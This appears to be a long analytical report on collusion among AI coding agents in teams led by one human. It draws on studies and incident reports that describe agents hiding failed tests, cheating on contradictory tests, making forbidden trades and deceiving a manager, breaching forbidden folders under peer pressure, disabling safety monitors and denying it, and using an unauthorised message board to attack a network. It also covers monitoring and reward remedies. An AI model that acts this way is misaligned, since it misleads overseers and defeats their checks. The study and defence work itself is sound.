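| 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 9 | 0 |

In a team of nine AI agents and one human lead, 36 of the 45 pairs are AI to AI, and the lead has no human colleague to ask whether something looks odd. The AI pairs are only opportunities to coordinate. An operator could leave them unused by routing every message through the lead, but the lead would then have to pass on everything the agents need from each other.

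### Speed, volume and a shared start

People working together can usually follow what the others are doing if they try. But coding agents write 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3, according to figures cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). One agent writes six to nine times as fast as the lead can read, and nine agents writing at once would be roughly 60 to 80 times as fast. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tests to finish, and nobody needs to read everything they write. Even so, Anthropic has reported that a single user task produces about 3,200 words, which take 13 minutes to read, so nine tasks would take about two hours. The lead has to work from a selection of this output, which the agents usually choose.

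Agents that run on copies of one model also start with a lot in common. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the parties bring with them, what has happened publicly since they began, and the current state of the work. Copies bring the same training, and a new agent soon catches up on the other two because it can read a project's record far faster than a new human colleague could.

### Who notices that the lead is missing something

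Suppose nine agents know that a tax authority has changed its codes, and the lead does not. Each agent then has eight teammates who know and one who doesn't. The same would be true if one of ten people had missed a meeting, but the others would probably remember who was absent. Klein and colleagues observe that people tend to assume others see events as they do, and consider this assumption reasonable in many settings. An agent that assumed this about the lead would often be wrong, because the agent can open every file it needs and the lead opens only a handful.

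The lead's ignorance also takes longer to notice. The agents use the tax codes constantly, so if one had the old codes, another would soon run into the error. The lead approves or rejects a change perhaps twice a day, and an approval based on a false belief looks like any other.

The agents also can't count on the lead to notice. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, who aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A lead who did this in the software team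 would depend entirely on what the testing agent chose to report.

The compact also requires a party to announce that it is dropping out. When a person stops working, the task usually stays undone until somebody asks about it, but when an agent gives up, another can take over almost at once, as happened with the missing file on the July message board. The lead then sees finished work and has no reason to ask why the first agent stopped, even if it thought the change was dangerous.

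### Who pays for the repair

Klein and colleagues count the effort of repairing common ground as part of the work of coordination. Between two agents, this takes little effort. An agent that needs to tell the lead something can write the message in seconds but may then wait an hour for an answer. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The signals these developers missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, and one developer described the delay as "wasting my agent's time".

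An agent may therefore have a reason to keep quiet even if it gains nothing from the lead's ignorance. Suppose that informing the lead holds up the work for 10 minutes, and that an uninformed lead will, with probability *q*, make a decision that takes 300 minutes to undo. Informing the lead is worth the delay if

300*q* > 10, or *q* > 3.3%.

Now suppose that the agent's score reflects the whole delay but only a tenth of the later damage, because most of the damage appears after the task has ended. The agent does best to inform the lead only if

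30*q* > 10, or *q* > 33%.

It will then stay silent about every gap with a risk between 3.3 and 33 percent. This silence counts as collusion under the working definition if each agent also stays silent because it has learned that the others do, and would have spoken up among agents that reported such gaps.

Staying informed also takes up the lead's time. If the agents found 60 gaps a day above the lower threshold and the lead spent five minutes on each, that alone would take five hours a day.

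### Who gives way

Under the compact, each party is meant to relax some of its own goals and habits for the sake of the others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 2026) studied who does this in 24-member groups of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers paired the members at random and asked both partners to describe the same abstract shape. The partners then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew whether a partner was a person or an agent running on a Qwen2.5 model.

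The researchers measured how similar in meaning the group's final descriptions were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. The group with three agents adopted the kind people tend to produce, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 adopted the kind the agents tend to produce, with words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". In every group with at least eight agents, people moved further towards the agents' original descriptions than the agents moved towards people's.

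Before the first exchange, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than the people's, and they changed less from round to round. A person who met one agent after another therefore kept seeing much the same wording, without any agent having to insist on it. In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance reversed, although people there agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

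An operator can partly control who gives way. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in groups with eight agents to keep more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by about 10 percent, and the agents' influence on the underlying ideas grew relative to their influence on the words. When they told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, agreement stayed about the same and the agents' influence on the ideas shrank. A smaller model was less consistent from round to round, and groups that included it agreed more, mostly on people's terms.

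The experiment used one family of models, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. The reported sample sizes suggest that it tested only one group for most proportions of agents to people, so different people might have produced a different result. The task was also to name shapes, which have no correct names. In the software team, the equivalent might be a gradual shift in what everyone means by "done", with the lead adopting the agents' meaning because every report uses it.

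Agreement among AI systems can also mislead people on questions that have a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70 percent of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too much on the advisers when the advisers strongly agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. The advisers were simple statistical models whose advice GPT-4o put into words, so they could not argue back as agents can. Earlier experiments with groups of robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which children conformed and adults tended to resist.

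How far agreement should persuade the lead depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. If three independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%.

Three copies of an agent that always make the same errors will agree, but they are right only 70 percent of the time. A lead who hears the same verdict from three agents needs to know how they reached it to tell whether they judged independently or would all make the same errors.

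### Predicting a group of predictable agents

An operator can test an agent thousands of times, far more often than they could test a person, but experiments on conventions show why this may not be enough to achieve interpredictability. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

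Groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and with three of the models they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. But some letters won more often than others, and testing agents individually did not always reveal which would win. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By the third game the rate was 56.3 percent, and groups then tended to settle on M as agents met partners who already favoured it.

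The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 percent of cases. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q in only 45 percent. Testing an agent with an empty memory could not have shown this. To predict the group's behavior, an operator would have to test agents with many different histories, or run whole groups.

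Agents can converge even without a reward for matching. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw the others' choices between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most of the ten models leaned towards the majority. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents even in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are now old, but more capable models generally coordinated in larger groups, so a team of ten present-day agents is unlikely to be too large to agree. A team lead could expect agreement but be unable to predict which option the agents will choose, because small early differences can decide the outcome.

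Conventions make a group easier to predict for anyone who knows them. Klein and colleagues list convention and precedent among the devices people use to coordinate. The agents on the July message board developed conventions for mailboxes and vetoes, which a person could have learned by reading the board. Each new convention makes the agents more predictable to each other but harder to understand for a lead who hasn't read the board.

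The lead's intuition may not help much either. People often predict what a partner will do by imagining themselves in the partner's place. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that people and agents responded in opposite ways to the same warning. Part of the study placed 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents in groups of 20. If the lead warns the team that a shortcut may soon become crowded, the agents may do the opposite of what the lead would do.

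### Redirecting the group

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established convention in the naming game. Once a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always chose the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 70B to 67 percent with Llama 2 70B. It also depended on which letter the group had settled on, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without stubborn agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent.

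One lead in a team of ten makes up 10 percent of it, which would be enough to change some of these conventions but far too little to change others. But a lead can also order the others to change, whereas the stubborn agents could only set an example. To give that order, the lead must first know that the convention exists.

Agents may also give less weight to a correction from outside their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a question and the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human label and no label was not significant.

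Adding one peer with the right answer did not reliably help. The researchers grouped peers by whether they were AI or human, by model family, or by an arbitrary colour. When a model's own group was wrong and the correct peer came from the other group, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 16.7 percent when no peer dissented. The increase was smallest when the dissenter was human. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7 percent and removed most of the effects of group membership. Agents that reason at length may therefore listen to a dissenting lead more readily than the models did without reasoning.

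Whether agents know that a person is present may also matter. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) found that agents favoured their own group when allocating benefits, and that this bias vanished when they learned that the other group was human. The bias could return when they were unsure. An agent that receives the lead's wishes through another agent's summary could easily be unsure whether they came from a person.

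Long and colleagues tested how well people redirect agents when they have better information. ParallelPilot is a tool that plans the work of several coding agents and shows their status on one screen. Sixteen developers did similar tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed 63 percent more tickets a minute and used 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31. These are some of their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

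| Statement | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Successfully redirected agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first two improvements were statistically significant, but the last two were not. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in control. Still, the participants' comments help explain the difference. One said that relying on the overview meant "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and another found it like becoming a manager, with less of the detail needed to step in. A lead can stop an agent after seeing only a status light, but needs to understand the code to tell the agent what to do instead.

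### The lead as a member

A lead who can barely follow the agents is arguably still a member of the team, because one person and nine agents can meet both criteria for joint activity, which are intention and interdependence. The lead decides what to release based on the agents' reports, and that decision determines what the agents do next. The criteria don't require the parties to work at the same speed or in equal numbers.

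Team members do not have to be in constant contact either. Relay runners coordinate closely only when they pass the baton, and the lead and the agents could do the same when a release is due.

As a member, the lead is entitled to facts that nobody thought to ask for, because every party to the compact must repair gaps it notices. The lead also has duties, such as telling the agents when priorities change, but may be unable to perform them. Each party is expected to acknowledge signals, and a person who receives 60 a day will ignore many of them. Klein and colleagues note that teams with a weak compact sometimes simplify their plans on purpose. A lead with nine agents might have to do the same to remain a member.

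### The lead as a principal

Developers who work with coding agents often describe their role as closer to a manager's. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), based on a study of 19 experienced developers, calls them supervisors who set direction, track progress and evaluate the output. Six participants in the two studies by Long and colleagues also compared their work to managing people.

On this reading, the agents work *for* the lead and owe honest reports because the lead has authority over them. Nobody has to show that the agents made a mutual commitment. The reading also explains why the lead may replace an agent but no agent may replace the lead. It holds up better than membership as the number of agents grows, because a principal doesn't have to keep up with the work, just as the restaurant owner in Tirole's example doesn't have to watch every table. Collusion then has the form Tirole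 described, a deal between supervisor and worker.

This reading is weak because it limits the agents' duties to their instructions. If the lead never asked about a risk, agents that failed to report it may not have disobeyed any instruction. An operator can add a general duty to report anything important, but the agents would largely owe the lead that duty anyway if the lead were a member of the team. The two positions can also overlap. Klein and colleagues include a boss's assignment among the reasons people enter into joint activity, so authority alone does not put the lead outside the team.

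### The lead as an outsider

A third possibility is that the joint activity takes place among the agents, and the lead only receives its results. This is a good description in many ways, because the agents adjust to each other from second to second, develop conventions and take over each other's work, while the lead does none of these things. The lead may not even help by trying. Klein and colleagues remark that a relay coach who told the runners exactly when to pass the baton would only add confusion. Calling the lead a member of such a team could mislead customers into thinking that a person was following the work.

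Clark held that speakers owe nothing to overhearers, so agents would not wrong the lead merely by keeping something to themselves. But outsiders can still be victims of collusion. Competition law, for example, protects a cartel's customers even though they don't belong to the cartel. Agents would be colluding in this sense if they jointly misled the lead or caused the lead a loss.

This description is hard to accept because the lead still signs off the release and answers to customers for it. An outsider with no claim to information can't reasonably take that responsibility. A lead who recognises their team in the description therefore has a reason to reorganise the team or stop signing off its releases.

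### Whether AI was ever a teammate

All three readings assume that agents can owe something or take part in a joint activity. Some people would reject this because they think AI was never a teammate and the compact was always between people. Klein and colleagues' definition supports this view, since it describes joint activity as the behaviour of "an ensemble of people". A person who breaks the compact can feel ashamed or lose a colleague's trust or a job, but an agent may have nothing comparable at stake, and the operator can delete it and start a copy.

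If the objection is right, the agents' apparent obligations belong to the people who configure and train them. When the reviewing agent leaves out failed tests, its operator and the company that trained it may have failed the lead, while the agent has merely malfunctioned. This keeps responsibility with parties who can pay compensation and change their conduct. It also means the theory applies to fewer relationships as agents replace people.

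But a teammate arguably does not have to be a person. In the same chapter, Klein and colleagues say that even animals take part in simple forms of joint activity, so they may not have meant the word "people" in their definition to exclude everything else. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes work that treats AI as a "team member with agency" and examines whether it shares an understanding of the task and each member's role.

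Experiments show that a team's composition makes a difference, but they do not settle whether AI acts as a teammate or a tool. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) summarises an experiment by McNeese and colleagues that compared teams of three people, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and three AIs. The all-human teams scored highest on team cognition, roughly how well the members thought together. Teams with AI scored higher on awareness of the situation. The AI systems had learned their task by trial and error, so they could not discuss it as language models can. Such results show how well a mixed team works, but an effective tool could produce the same scores as a teammate.

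For the lead, the dispute mostly affects who should answer for a failure. The lead needs to learn about the failed tests whether the agents or the operator owe that information. The dispute also affects the remedy. If agents can take part in a compact, it makes sense to instruct and train them to honour it. If they cannot, the lead should trust their assurances less and ask for more from the people who supply them.

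### The software team under each reading

The three readings agree on the most serious cases but differ on facts nobody asked for. In each row of this table, the agents act on a shared expectation that none of them will tell the lead.

| What the agents do | Lead as member | Lead as principal | Lead as outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave failed tests out of their reports | Collusion | Collusion, because the lead assigned them to report on quality | Collusion, because the reports mislead the lead |
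| Let the testing agent do the reviewing agent's work to save time | Collusion if the lead relies on a separate review | Collusion, because it defeats the assignment | Collusion only if they present it as a separate review or it causes harm |
| Keep quiet about a component that will soon stop receiving security fixes | Collusion if it could change the lead's decision | Collusion only if their instructions include a general duty to report | No collusion unless harm follows |

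The choice of reading matters most in the last row, because a lead who can't follow the work can't know what to ask about. The best basis for an AI-majority team is therefore probably the principal's authority, together with the member's right to be told things without asking. Authority does not depend on the lead keeping pace with the agents, or on whether an agent can make a commitment. The right to be told has to come from the theory of joint activity, and the operator has to write it into the instructions, since nobody can assume that the agents have tacitly agreed to it.

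Even if only people can make agreements, the agents can cause a person to break one by staying silent. Suppose the lead has promised to warn the colleague in customer support about any security risk. If the agents don't tell the lead that the component is a risk, the lead breaks that promise without knowing it.

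## Ways to keep the human members informed

Collusion requires coordination, withholding information and a conflict of goals or interests, so removing any one of the three prevents it. Researchers have tested some remedies, but others are only proposals, and all have drawbacks for the team.

### Less coordination between agents

An operator can give agents fewer ways to talk to each other. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much performance this might lose. It describes a model trained to act as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them share files and a message board. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0 percent and a single agent scored 23.8 percent. But across the paper's benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths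 of the average gain. Eight agents that worked separately, with a selector choosing among their answers, scored about as well as the organisation.

The organisation's main advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it took about a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the separate agents. It did not help on coding benchmarks, so a software team might lose less than expected if its agents talked less, although a testing agent still has to know what has changed.

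The main objection is that closing a channel may not end coordination. The July message board and the sellers that kept prices high without messages are both examples. Wiping agents' memories can end coordination, but the agents then lose what they know about the project.

Using models from different companies makes it less likely that the reviewing agent will repeat the coding agent's mistakes. It helps less once two agents are in the habit of accepting each other's work without reading it. Cahyono replaced one agent in each such pair with a newcomer that ran on a different model. When accepting was still rewarded, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The remaining agent usually kept accepting, so collusion resumed as soon as the newcomer learned to accept too. When the reward stopped and the newcomer ran on the same model, the newcomer never accepted, but the remaining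 agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

Diversity may not protect agents from a bad example either. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents coding tasks with five tests each. One test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. A scripted fourth teammate either said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent.

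| Share of agents that cheated | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 teams of one model each | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| 60 teams with models from three companies | 60.0% | 65.0% | 71.7% |

There were too few mixed teams for a firm comparison, but nothing in the figures suggests that mixing models helped.

### Less withholding

An operator can instruct agents to tell the lead about any agreement they make with each other that changes what they check, skip, accept or report. This rule is narrow enough to write down in advance, unlike a rule to disclose everything that matters. It remains a proposal, and its main weakness is that agents can influence each other without making an agreement or mentioning the influence.

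Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test in which an agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions prohibited it from opening. The agent opened the folder in 44 percent of runs when none of its ten scripted teammates changed position, and in 98 percent when eight did. Across more than 400 violations, it never gave a teammate as a reason. Some agents in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues did acknowledge their teammates' influence, and one told the user that it had followed "the team's established practice". Requiring agents to disclose how other agents influenced them would therefore reveal only some of that influence.

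Shared records let people see what agents are doing without relying on the agents to volunteer it, but somebody still has to act on what the records show. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

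Telling agents that a person reads their channel may encourage them to use it to reach that person. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. In those teams, 6.3 percent of agents posted about their own task, which the instructions forbade, compared with 3.2 percent in the other teams. Of the 68 posts in the experiment, most pointed out a contradictory test, and 12 were addressed to "the team lead", although there was no lead. Very few agents posted, so this evidence is only suggestive.

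Checking summaries against the raw record would catch omissions that a busy lead would miss. Suppose the log shows that 11 of 12 groups of tests passed, but an agent reports that "all tests passed." A simple program could compare the report with the log and alert the lead. For claims that a program cannot check, the lead could compare a random tenth of the summaries with the record. If agents hid something in the summary of every release and each check revealed it, they would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of going unnoticed for ten releases and about a 10 percent chance for 22.

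This remedy is also a proposal, and it fails if agents can change the record or switch off the check. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents disabled safety checks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One agent suppressed security alerts because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack to cover safety notifications too. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it. As far as the disclosure shows, neither case involved a coalition. Even so, the operator of a software team should keep the log and the comparison program out of the agents' reach, and a lead who asks for fewer messages should say that warnings are exempt.

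### Agents that report each other

An agent can also tell the lead what another agent has done. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, every agent wrote a final report to the user, where it could mention the teammate that admitted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the teammate in 90.0 percent of its reports, or 96.7 percent when it knew that an auditor read the chat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7 percent either way. The other five models did so in 0 to 20 percent, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report.

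The choice of model affected reporting far more than the presence of an auditor did. Across all models, agents reported the teammate 31.0 percent of the time with an auditor and 29.0 percent without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was easy for the Claude agents because they never cheated, so they could report the teammate without admitting any wrongdoing of their own.

Reporting can decline with further training. Zarov and colleagues rewarded all the agents in an organisation for its joint result, and tested saved versions of the model in three scenarios as training went on. In one, agents could take control from a human committee. In another, agents playing a part for the researchers pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, engineers faced pressure to sign a false safety report. The agents almost always refused to do the harmful thing, but their reports to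 people changed:

| Scenario | What the researchers counted | Early in training | At its lowest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| False safety report | Engineers who reported it to the regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |

The July agents might have stayed silent even with a prominent reporting channel. At the end of training, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 70 percent of the cyberattack runs, but none did. The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this by training a comparable model with a reward for reports.

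Someone also has to read the reports that agents make. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) mentions a collective of 100 agents that tried to prove mathematical conjectures. Some agents complained about fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued because nobody was monitoring the complaints and the agents could not remove a proof themselves.

### Rewards for evidence and reports

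If a team earns a reward for every finished task, an agent that stops an unsafe task loses the reward for itself and all its teammates. Casheekar and Tangirala study how random audits could counteract this by fining agents that stayed silent about an unsafe task. But even when the fines make reporting the best policy for the team, training may not lead a silent team to adopt it.

The software team can illustrate the problem. Suppose that all three agents know a change is unsafe, and that the team earns 10 points if it ships. A report from any one of them blocks it. Each silent agent can expect to pay an average fine of 5. The agents are copies of one model, so training changes their probability of silence, *p*, together, but each decides separately whether to report. The team's expected reward is

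10*p*³ − 15*p*.

| Probability that each agent stays silent | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | −5.0 |
| 90% | −6.2 |
| 70% | −7.1 |
| 40% | −5.4 |
| 0% | 0.0 |

Reporting every time is better than constant silence. But training usually proceeds in small steps, and the first step away from silence makes the result worse. When the other two agents are silent, one agent's report loses the team 10 points and avoids only that agent's fine of 5. Training therefore pushes the agents back to silence. To prevent this, the average fine would have to exceed 10 per agent, or 30 in total.

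Training the agents separately, so that each has its own policy, lowers the total expected fine needed to make all three report from 30 to a little over 10. The auditor can concentrate on one agent and raise its expected fine just above 10, so that it learns to report regardless of what the others do. The change then no longer ships, so the other two gain nothing from silence and even a tiny fine is enough to make them report.

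Casheekar and Tangirala tested this idea on small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. Teams completed unsafe tasks 33.59 percentage points less often when agents that saw the same task had separate networks than when the researchers assigned agents to networks at random. Only 9 of 48 runs nearly eliminated unsafe tasks while still completing at least 90 percent of the legitimate ones. The networks were much simpler than language models, and the auditor could always verify whether an agent had stayed silent, which a team lead often cannot do.

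Others propose rewarding agents for reports. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests bounties for agents that report violations, and whistleblower agents rewarded only for finding collusion. Because rewards could encourage false reports, *Breaking the Secret* (2026) requires a reporting agent to put down a deposit. The paper proves that rational agents would then report a coalition instead of joining it, provided the rewards are large enough. Language models may not be rational in this sense, since Cahyono's colluding pairs kept accepting unread work despite a penalty. Rewards for evidence have worked at least once with language models, when Luo and colleagues trained agents to wait for the complete log, but only in one game.

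### Training against joint deception

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents more honest in general instead of rewarding particular reports. They simulated an investment firm in which one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third decides and reports to the manager. The agents receive a confidential tip about a merger that they may not legally trade on. In 62 percent of runs across seven models, teams traded on the tip, hid this in their report and kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. Single agents did all three in 31 percent of runs.

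The PACT method first trains a small model on general examples of honesty, such as admitting an earlier lie. None of the examples involve trading. A larger model learns from some of the same examples and then writes its own answers to new prompts. At each word or part of a word in those answers, training moves the larger model's probabilities for what comes next closer to the small model's.

| Runs with sustained deception | Single agent | Team |
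|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After learning from honesty examples | 16% | 30% |
| After PACT | 6% | 15% |

The training did little harm to the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the largest drop for any model was 3.19 percentage points. It worked less well when the agents faced a threat to the firm's survival. Teams still kept up the deception in 28 percent of those runs after PACT.

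At least in the first stage, the training did more to prevent the misconduct than the lying about it. Before training, teams made the forbidden trade in 68 percent of runs, and about 91 percent of those that traded kept up the deception. After the honesty examples, 37 percent traded, and about 81 percent of those still deceived the manager to the end. A lead could therefore expect fewer hidden incidents, but should not count on hearing about those that still occur. The figures don't show how many teams colluded under the working definition, because only the third agent wrote the report and the other two may not have expected it to lie.

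### What the software team would give up

The channels, memory and common ground that let agents work well together also let them leave people out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls this a "difficult balance". For example, in the training by Zarov and colleagues, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, while reports to people declined in two of the three scenarios.

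Suppose the three agents in the software team run on the same model, talk freely, remember earlier releases and share a score for every change that ships. The next table changes one of these features at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Change | What the lead gains | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents talk only through the lead | Sees every result and explanation they exchange | More than three hours a day, if ten questions each wait 20 minutes |
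| The reviewing agent forgets earlier releases | Its standards can't slip gradually from release to release | It no longer recognises a defect it has seen before |
| The reviewing agent runs on another company's model | Errors that the two agents are less likely to share | Shorthand, so explanations take longer |
| Agents must disclose agreements about checks | A chance to overrule a decision to skip tests | Time to write and read the disclosures |
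| A program compares test reports with the log | Learns of failures even if all three agents stay silent | Freedom to run quick tests that leave no standard record |
| Agents can report each other to the lead | Another source of bad news | Time spent on false alarms |
| The score rewards evidence and confirmed reports, not releases | Agents no longer lose points by revealing a failure | Speed, since agents will hold up more changes |

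In the case of the failed tests, using a different model or a shorter memory would not help much by itself, because all three agents can see the result. Routing every message through the lead would reveal the result but slow down all the other work. The comparison program would also reveal it, with much less delay.

The program would not help if the agents kept quiet about a component that will soon stop receiving security fixes, because this is not on any list of things the lead should hear about. In such cases the lead depends on an agent choosing to speak up, so the choice of model and the reward for reporting matter more. An operator can sensibly start with automatic checks on everything the lead is known to need, and restrict the agents' communication only where those checks leave a serious risk.

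### What developers and public bodies have done

OpenAI says its agents are meant to stay isolated from each other in most training and evaluation. In a fraction of cases, it lets them delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. The company named unauthorised communication as one of four patterns of misbehaviour behind the July attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*.

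OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans for tighter network access, monitoring of chains of thought, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the monitoring combines classifiers that read a model's activations with automated investigators. Such monitoring suits agents like those in July, which wrote down their plans openly. But Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express (*When AI agents slip the leash*) that current monitoring systems are likely to miss coordination that is visible only across the group as a whole.

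METR and Redwood's independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's plan. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents at AI companies, and that these investigations establish whether copies of a model colluded. Cotra, one of the July investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", and called for rules that apply to every company.

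Public bodies have so far offered principles and voluntary commitments. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, auditability, legibility, human oversight and "multi-agent stability". A White House accord with AI companies provides for external auditors but is also voluntary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
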